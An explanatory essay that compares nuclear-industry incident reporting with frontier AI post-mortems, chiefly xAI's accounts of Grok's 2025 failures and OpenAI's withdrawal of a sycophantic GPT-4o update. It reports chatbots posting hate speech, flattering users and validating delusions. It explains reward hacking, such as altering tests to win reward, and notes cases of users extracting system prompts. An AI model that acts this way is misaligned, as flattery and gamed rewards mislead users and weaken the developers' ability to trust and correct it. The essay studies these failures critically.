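# How frontier AI developers report near misses and assign blame for safety failures

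## What nuclear organizations show about reporting failures

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. When one of their models misbehaves or a safety procedure fails, they sometimes publish a post-mortem explaining what happened, why, and what will change. Many of these concern near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents, but most of what the public knows comes from documents the companies chose to write.

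Nuclear power has a longer record than AI of companies' accounts of their own failures. That record is also better checked, because investigators with access to documents and witnesses have compared what companies reported with what happened. Three patterns recur in it. Operator blame means attributing a failure to whoever was nearest to it without examining the conditions that led to it. Selective reporting means recording or disclosing some failures, or some facts about them, while omitting others that matter. Commercial pressure is the influence of schedules, revenue or competition on a safety decision.

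### Two views of learning from accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that organizations in charge of dangerous technology learn reliably from their mistakes. He studied formerly classified archives on US nuclear weapons and found a history of close calls despite an apparently excellent safety record. The book builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory (1984), which holds that some serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways with little slack.

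Sagan argues that an organization can review its failures many times and still learn little, because the reviews rely on bad records. The causes of an accident are usually open to more than one interpretation, and the people who write the account deny responsibility because their careers and budgets depend on which interpretation is accepted. Staff who expect punishment report late, in part, or not at all. Over time, the organization rewrites the history until a close call looks like proof that the safeguards worked.

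High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. They studied organizations that run hazardous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and looked for common features. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several, including backup channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a danger to act on it, constant training, and learning from earlier accidents and near misses. In their view, trial and error works as long as the errors are small and people talk about them.

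The debate between normal accident theory and high reliability theory remains unresolved. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, proposed a formal system for learning from incidents as a bridge between the two theories. The optimism of high reliability theory depends on accurate records of near misses, and without them Sagan's pessimism follows almost automatically. The quality of those written accounts is therefore worth examining in its own right.

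### The stuck valve and the accident at Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost water flow to its steam generator. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators judged their water supply by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. That level rose even as the pressure fell, so they wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling pumps. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the crew shut a second valve after about 20 minutes.

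These details come from the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), which treated the event as a precursor, the term safety specialists use for a smaller event with the same cause as a later serious one. At the time, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, warned in a memorandum that the same mistake under other circumstances could lead to a very serious accident. He urged the company to send clear instructions to operators, but it sent none. In the Commission's words, the warning "fell between the cracks".

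An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also pointed out the danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, sent Babcock & Wilcox a similar analysis that April. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to respond and never passed the concern on to its other customers. It also hadn't told them that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times.

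Thirteen months after the memorandum, on March 28, 1979, the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, although it registered only that a signal to close had been sent. The light had been added after the same valve stuck a year earlier, so a fix for that incident helped mislead the operators during the accident. With more than 100 alarms going off and the pressurizer level rising, they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for over two hours, and the core was severely damaged.

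The operators were easy to blame for the accident. Time reported on the regulator's own staff investigation under the title *Human error is to blame*. Meanwhile, Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, was showing visitors a film that attributed the accident to "a complex combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures", an explanation that did not mention management.

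The Kemeny Commission agreed that the Three Mile Island accident would have been fairly insignificant had the operators left the cooling on, but it denied that this was the fundamental cause. The operators' training had not prepared them for such an event, the written procedures could lead a reader to do the wrong thing, and the control room was badly designed for an emergency. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse strongly supports this reasoning. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, reports that the two crews responded in virtually the same way for the first twenty minutes. Because crews at both plants made the same mistake, replacing one of them would not have fixed much.

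The Commission also identified a fault that applies to near misses in general, a lack of "closure". People raised and studied important safety issues, but nobody resolved them or told those who most needed to know. For example, Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated the 1977 event before the accident.

### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

The same Ohio plant is also an example of commercial pressure. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of reactors like Davis-Besse to check the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid for cracks by December 31, or to justify running without an inspection. Inspecting required a shutdown, and the plant's owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), wanted to wait for a refuelling stop already planned for the end of March 2002. The two sides settled on mid-February.

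GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that workers then found a pineapple-sized cavity where leaking boric acid had eaten through the six-inch steel lid. (The GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, investigates for Congress.) Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained. It was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had given way, the reactor would have lost its coolant, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

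FENOC's own inquiry into why its staff had missed the corrosion produced the kind of frank evidence that companies seldom volunteer. Investigators conducted more than 120 interviews and reviewed about 700 documents. In a slide presentation, *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), the company said that from the mid-1990s its managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required. Staff assumed that problems were not serious until someone proved otherwise. A 1996 report of boric acid on the reactor lid stayed open for two years and nine months before the plant downgraded and closed it. Pay incentives at senior levels rewarded production more than safety.

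There is less agreement about the delay itself. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company a financial loss had driven the regulator's decision "in large part". The agency's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of the whole commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He said that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that a short delay raised no significant safety concern, that the cracks in the tubes were of the size and type the staff had predicted, and that the staff had not known about the corrosion. The GAO did not settle the question of motive, but it found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted.

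Criminal investigators later uncovered false statements to the NRC that the slides had not mentioned. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) reports that FENOC admitted the government could prove its employees had knowingly made these statements while arguing for the delay. The settlement included a penalty reflecting the revenue the company had earned by putting off the inspection. Two former employees were convicted, and an appeals court upheld both convictions, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says* (2010). FENOC's team had set out to learn why staff failed to find the corrosion, not what the company had told its regulator, so its post-mortem was candid about production pressure but did not mention the letters.

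### Two sets of records at TEPCO

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) kept reactor inspection reports in Japanese and English that did not match. Through the 1990s, at several reactors, the English version mentioned cracks in the core shroud, a steel structure inside the reactor, and the Japanese version omitted them. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, published in 2002, lists such practices. In one case from 1993, workers repaired a cracked part with four clamps and painted the clamps black to hide them. In another, staff gave November 1996 as the discovery date for cracks they had found in September. When the ministry sent inspectors in 1998 after an anonymous tip, TEPCO deleted the cracks from its report, asked for the English version to be changed to match, and hid the cracks with a metal plate.

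An employee of a General Electric subsidiary that inspected TEPCO's plants exposed the company by writing to the authorities in July 2000 under his real name. According to unnamed sources in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), the regulator then gave his name to TEPCO. The government maintained that it had put his anonymity first. TEPCO's chronology, *Outline of Related Events*, dates the ministry's first query, a telephone call, to July 4, 2000, and the first public disclosure to August 29, 2002. TEPCO's chairman and president announced their resignations four days after the disclosure.

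TEPCO's own *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) found inappropriate conduct in 16 of 29 suspected cases. It held the power stations as a whole responsible, and ultimately the top managers of the nuclear division, but not the maintenance workers, who in its view could hardly have broken with precedent. According to the report, everyone's main concern had been to finish inspections and restart the plants on schedule, which led to the idea that problems need not be reported if they were harmless.

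That idea defeats the purpose of reporting, though it sounds reasonable. If the people who judge an event harmless can then leave it unreported, nobody else can check their judgement. TEPCO maintained that none of the 16 cases had posed a safety problem, and the regulator agreed that there was no serious direct effect on safety. But three days after the report, TEPCO disclosed eight more cases in *Additional Cases Found Regarding the Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002).

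### Confidential peer review

American utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, an arrangement that counts against Sagan's pessimism. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes its four main programs: it sends teams to evaluate each plant, accredits training, offers help to plants in difficulty, and analyses events at one plant and circulates the lessons to the others. Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do the last of these.

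Utilities had a selfish reason to take part and to care about one another's standards, because an accident at one plant would damage them all. Together they gave the institute enough authority to press a weak member to improve. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this mutual dependence. The book, based on well over a hundred interviews, depicts appalling safety practices before the accident and a surprisingly successful system of self-regulation after it. The institute still has an official role, and prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) jointly with the regulator.

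A plant manager may speak more freely to visiting colleagues if the notes stay confidential, but the public then has to take the result on trust. Replying to a request for records, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2019) explained that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) considered its reports confidential commercial information. One of the reports in question was numbered 56-81, which suggests that it was almost forty years old.

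Peer review also has limits. Davis-Besse was part of the INPO system, yet acid ate into the lid there over several years, two decades after the institute began work. The institute is therefore good evidence that competitors can share near misses when they all stand to lose, but much weaker evidence that such sharing can replace an outside inspector.

### Where the blameless post-mortem comes from

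Software companies faced similar problems with website outages. In 2012 John Allspaw, an engineering leader at the online marketplace Etsy, described how the company reviewed outages, in a text that also appears on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013). Allspaw drew on accident research, especially that of the safety scholar Sidney Dekker, who gave the name "Bad Apple Theory" to the belief that removing careless people removes error. Etsy instead held blameless post-mortems, in which the company looked for faults in the system and did not punish the people involved.

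If a company punishes the engineer who caused an outage, other engineers learn to keep quiet about what they did and saw. Managers then know less about how the work really gets done, hidden weaknesses stay in place, and the next failure becomes more likely. An engineer who feels safe can explain why a bad command looked sensible at the time, and the company needs that explanation to prevent a repeat. InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems* (2014) reports that the practice had spread to other software firms, including Chef and GitHub.

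Allspaw wrote of balancing safety with accountability, not of removing accountability. The nuclear cases suggest two ways that balance can fail. Two people at Davis-Besse were guilty of a crime, and a review that refused on principle to ask who had misled the regulator would have missed it. TEPCO's report shows that a company can avoid blaming its maintenance staff and still have spent a decade hiding cracks. Blamelessness also works best among colleagues inside a company who already know the facts. A published post-mortem is also read by customers, regulators and investors, and its authors have reasons to protect the company as well as the staff.

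### The operator in an AI incident

The operator in a nuclear plant is a person at a control panel, but the closest actor in an AI incident may be an employee who changed a setting, a contractor who built a test, or the model itself. The last possibility complicates matters, partly because of how developers make these systems.

A developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text, then trains it by reward. The model attempts many tasks. A program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Sometimes a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by altering a test instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one source of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend.

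Many current models work as agents, which carry out a task by taking many actions with software tools. Before release, developers usually test them in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers can check this text, called the chain of thought, for bad intentions or mistakes, but it may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of what led to an action.

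When a company explains that "the model" broke out of a test or deceived a user, the statement may be true, as it was true that the crew at Three Mile Island turned down the cooling. But the developer chose the rewards, built the sandbox, granted the permissions and decided what to monitor. The Kemeny Commission could fault a utility for training its operators badly, but an AI developer bears more responsibility than the utility did because its training produced the model itself.

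### Three tests for a public post-mortem

Each nuclear pattern gives readers a test for published accounts. A company may do well on one test and badly on another, as both FENOC and TEPCO did, so the tests do not produce a single grade.

A company is blaming the operator when its explanation ends with the employee, contractor or model nearest the event and its remedies only dismiss, retrain or restrict that one actor. Naming the operator is not enough to establish this, since the Kemeny Commission also named the operators but went on to examine other causes. A company avoids the pattern by also describing the conditions: who approved the change, what the instructions and permissions were, which precursors had occurred, who received the warnings and what they did with them. The remedies should change those conditions, and ideally the company should later check that they work, since the indicator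 light that misled operators at Three Mile Island had itself been installed as a remedy.

Selective reporting is harder to detect because it requires a second source to compare with the company's account, such as a whistleblower, an outside investigator, a leaked record or a later statement by the same company. Signs of it include outsiders disclosing the event first, or the company blurring the date of discovery, telling different audiences different things, or withholding events because it judged them harmless. Selective reporting is less likely if the company states when it found the problem and whom it told, explains how it searched and where it could not look, and lets outsiders examine the underlying records. A rising number of cases may mean that the first account was incomplete or that the company kept looking, and the eight cases TEPCO added probably reflect some of both.

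The strongest evidence of commercial pressure is that decision-makers were warned before a deadline and kept it for reasons of revenue, schedule or competition. Pay and promotion rules that reward speed over safety are also evidence. A launch close in time to a failure is weak evidence by itself, because decision-makers can readily offer another reason for their decision, as Meserve did in his reply to the inspector general, and that reason may be the real one. Evidence against commercial pressure includes a launch that the company postponed or a product it withdrew at real cost, or a safety case that was written before the decision and would have been valid whatever the date. A company's silence about commercial pressure is little evidence either way. FENOC admitted to production pressure only after workers had found the hole in the reactor lid, and prosecutors took another four years to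 reveal what the company had said to keep the plant running.

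## xAI's explanations for Grok's behaviour in 2025

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. Grok's answers caused an outcry in February, May and July 2025, and each time xAI explained what had gone wrong. The harm was limited to offensive or slanted text. Because Grok posts in public, outsiders could compare the explanations with what users had seen.

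All three explanations concern Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a user's message. The model reads both together, so changing the instructions changes its answers without retraining. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, stressed how quickly such changes take effect in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

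Because edits take effect so quickly, it matters who can make them. One person's mistake affects every conversation that uses the prompt. Software companies commonly require a second engineer to approve a change before it goes live. If an employee can skip that step, the company has either not built the check or not enforced it, and the next careless or ill-intentioned employee can skip it too. The organization is then at fault even when the employee was plainly in the wrong.

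### February: an employee from OpenAI

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Within days, users got it to answer that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who ran engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". Staff responded by adding an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

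Around February 23, a user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions. The instructions included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Babuschkin confirmed on X that the instruction was real. As Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should" and that Musk had played no part.

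He promised no other remedy, although his account suggested that one was needed. According to eWeek, he told users that code reviewers had missed the change, so a check existed and had failed. He also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the instruction would help. Only days earlier, xAI had used the prompt to suppress an embarrassing answer about the same two men, so the employee had arguably absorbed the company's culture and was imitating it.

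The reference to OpenAI does not explain how the edit got through, and it shifted blame from xAI to a company whose executives Musk had been feuding with for years. However, Babuschkin did not name the employee, and he wrote that "people make mistakes". He was also right that users caught the problem because they could read the prompt.

### May: an "unauthorized modification"

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk had often promoted, in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked Grok "is this true?" It replied about attacks on white farmers. Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had written the response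 into its instructions.

xAI's explanation came late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025). The company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This had violated its policies and bypassed its review process for prompt changes. IT-Online quotes the remedies. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

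Golbeck's observation supports xAI's account of the immediate cause, but xAI did not disclose who made the change or how that person got around the review, as the article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* points out. xAI's statement did not explicitly say that an employee was responsible, though the promised checks on employees imply it. The Associated Press nevertheless attributed the change to an employee, and two months later CNN's Gold wrote in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company had blamed a "rogue employee", a phrase that does not appear in the May statement.

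Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* guessed that Musk had made the change, but acknowledged having no proof and suggested that staff might equally have made it to please him. xAI could have reduced such speculation without naming anyone by giving the person's role, the kind of access they had used, and whether the new checks would also apply to senior managers.

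The February incident was a precursor to the one in May, since in both cases someone put a political instruction into Grok's prompt and the review did not stop it. After the May incident, xAI sensibly promised to strengthen the review, but three months earlier Babuschkin had told the public that the system was working.

### July: outdated instructions

The third and worst failure came on July 8, 2025, when Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to block hate speech "since being made aware of the content", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

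A full explanation followed overnight on July 11–12. It appeared on Grok's account, but *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) judged it to be an official statement, not something the chatbot had generated. The website *Groks instructies* has a copy. xAI apologized and said the failure came from a code update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok was meant to follow. xAI disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, roughly 16 hours later.

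Engineers ran experiments to find which instructions had caused the problem. These included ablations, in which they removed parts of the text and observed how the answers changed. They singled out three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI said these lines together led Grok to match the views already present in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

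xAI said it had deleted the old instructions, rerun the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. It also promised to publish the new prompt. This was a far more useful account than the one in May. It gave times, quoted the text at fault, described a mechanism and blamed no employee.

xAI's explanation started too late, because Grok had posted antisemitic replies before the July 7 update that xAI called the root cause. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes replies about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood that Gizmodo had reported on Sunday, July 6. Over the same weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez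 dates the change to Monday and adds that such claims had to be substantiated.

The July 12 statement did not mention this instruction, although the instruction pushed Grok in much the same direction as one of the old lines. The old code may still explain why Grok became so much worse on July 8, but it cannot explain the replies from July 6.

Before the public instruction appeared, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The New York Times found in its tests that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though Grok still leaned left on social topics. The weekend change was therefore probably a deliberate response to Musk's complaint.

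There is less evidence of commercial pressure. Nolan noted that xAI had built Grok 3 in record time, and one of the faulty lines was an instruction to give engaging replies, but neither fact shows that managers overrode a warning to meet a deadline or protect revenue.

### Whether the May remedies were working in July

xAI was publishing its prompts by July, which is how outsiders learned of the "politically incorrect" instruction. But the software developer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and did not find it. Willison (2025) noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. Some of the old block had been public before. The Associated Press had seen the sentence about not deferring to "mainstream authority or media" on GitHub in May, and the same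 sentence was among the instructions that returned in July. No evidence suggests that xAI hid the rest on purpose. Still, the public could not rely on the published text to be the text Grok was following.

An accurate public copy would have helped outsiders diagnose the problem but might not have prevented it. Hansen and others noticed and criticized the weekend's change but could not reverse it. Published prompts also don't show the other ways of steering a model. In April, The Decoder had found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the leading spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for more openness about these other methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point", according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The researcher DiResta had warned in May, in *We're all trying to find the guy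 who did this*, that publishing prompts could turn out to be "transparency theater". She wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision.

It is harder to tell whether the promised review was in place. xAI had promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but in July the prompt changed as a side effect of a change to other code. A reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt would have missed this. A test of the finished system, with all its instructions assembled, would have been much more likely to catch the old lines. xAI said that it normally ran such tests before releasing changes to Grok, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but it did not say whether it had run them on the July 7 update. The remedy depends on whether the tests missed the problem or were not run.

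The timeline casts doubt on whether the round-the-clock team xAI promised in May existed or had the authority to switch Grok off. The update went live late in the evening, but xAI said its staff noticed bad replies "on the morning of July 8", and they took at least three more hours to disable Grok. A team on duty overnight with that authority should have been able to act sooner. The July statement mentioned monitoring by technical staff and help from users, but not the promised team. It also did not review how any of the May measures had performed, which would have been the most useful thing for xAI to examine after a second failure in eight weeks.

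### Later explanations

On July 15, xAI explained two further faults, both in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, which had come from the previous week's failure. When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and aligned itself with them. xAI published the corrected instructions along with the explanation, in keeping with its May promise, and Willison linked to them. By November, xAI was regularly publishing Grok's full system prompts, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none for their leading systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

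Members of Congress asked what xAI had done before release to prevent antisemitic output, and set a deadline of August 11 (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). That month, xAI's head of legal affairs replied to a letter led by three House members, calling the July posts the result of "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. This explanation was simpler than the company's July 12 statement and left out the deliberate change made over the weekend. Senator Rosen, who had led a bipartisan letter to xAI, later said the company had answered none of the letter's questions, according to her office.

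SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and inherited investigations into sexualized images made with Grok. In its filing for a stock-market listing, SpaceX cited allegations that people had used its AI products to create explicit images without consent and sexualized content depicting children. It warned that it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, as had already happened, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

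The filing was written to warn investors, not to explain how Grok came to produce the images. It lists Grok's "spicy" mode as a risk, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. That amounts to admitting that a feature the company chose to offer could cause harm, but not that this feature produced the images under investigation.

### Where xAI put the blame

The February incident clearly meets the operator-blame test. Babuschkin's explanation went no further than blaming an employee and that employee's previous job, and the only remedy was to undo the edit. He mentioned that code review had failed but did not treat this as a problem to fix.

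xAI was entitled to attribute the May failure to an unauthorized change, since such a change can be the true immediate cause of a failure. It also promised to address the conditions that had allowed the change, which a company intent only on blaming an individual would not have done. But it did not disclose how the person had bypassed the review, so nobody outside the company could judge whether the new checks would stop someone from doing so again.

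The July account mostly avoided blaming people. It named no individual, and its remedies dealt with the system. However, xAI said it had disabled Grok "due to increased abusive usage", which suggests that users were at fault, although Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references had come without any prompting. The larger weakness is that xAI explained what went wrong in the code but not who had approved the update or why instructions it had abandoned could still reach a live product.

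## OpenAI's post-mortem on the flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people. The company had released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users quickly complained about unearned praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, The New York Times).

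Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. On Tuesday it published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A much fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. Willison (2025), who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem on an outage.

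### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's personality by training the model further, first on examples of ideal answers and then by rewarding it for answers that score well. Each score combines several weighted signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is useful, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

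In a hypothetical example, a user proposes a bad business plan. An honest answer earns 8 points from the primary signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer earns 5 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 80 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If its share falls to 50 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6, and training makes flattering answers more common, which resembles reward hacking.

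The system prompt may have contributed too. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt, and Fortune (2025) quoted an instruction in it to "match the user's vibe". xAI later blamed a similar instruction for Grok's behaviour in July. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI staff blamed a system message. The May 2 post mentions changing the system prompt only as a quick fix, so it probably left out a contributing cause.

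### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. It ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It ran safety tests, mostly for help that a malicious user could misuse, but also on questions about suicide and health. Expert staff talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage.

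None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a rival developer, had built one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

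The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch the fault because, like the new reward signal, it mostly measured users' approval. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test, so the good result seemed to confirm that the update was sound but gave OpenAI little independent evidence of it.

### The decision to launch

Only the expert staff noticed anything wrong, and some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers" were enough reason to hold back an update that had good test results. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users who had tried the model.

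OpenAI wrote that releasing the update was "the wrong call." It admitted that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, that its own tests were neither broad nor deep enough, and that its release notes had said too little about the changes. The company blamed neither any employee nor the model, and it accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. This makes its account a better example of a blameless post-mortem than any of xAI's explanations.

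OpenAI's most important remedy was a promise to treat hallucination (a model's invention of facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even when the A/B results looked good. Under that rule, the April warning could have stopped the update.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

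### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The employees gave the same technical cause as OpenAI, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, but they described the warning more specifically than the company did.

Staff called the April version HH. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

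OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team raised the issue on Slack but not in its formal test report. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Still, a reader of the post-mortem would imagine a few testers with a vague sense of unease, not a team that had identified the problem and set up a channel to discuss it.

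OpenAI was also vague in the post-mortem about the numbers that outweighed the warning. It listed "usage patterns" among what A/B tests measure, but said only that users in this test seemed to like the model. It did not mention daily return visits, which by April had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. These facts do not contradict OpenAI's explanation of the training fault, but they make the launch decision harder to excuse.

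### The version OpenAI restored

The most serious omission is that the version OpenAI went back to also flattered users. That version, called GG internally, had been released in late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", which was true in comparison with HH. After the withdrawal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included GG, and OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

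OpenAI introduced the thumbs-up signal in the April update, so that signal cannot explain why the March version was sycophantic. xAI's July explanation has the same weakness, because xAI blamed an update for behaviour that had begun before it.

A broader cause is more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. Training on users' preferences had probably already produced a tendency to flatter, which the April signal then strengthened.

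An earlier sign of trouble came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The newspaper did not attribute these cases to the few days when HH was in use.

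People suing OpenAI for damages also allege harm outside those days. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his religious delusions in February and March 2025, before he attempted suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns Allan Brooks, whose delusions allegedly began in May, after OpenAI restored the earlier version, GG. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler examined Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86 percent of their communications and flattered him in 91 percent.

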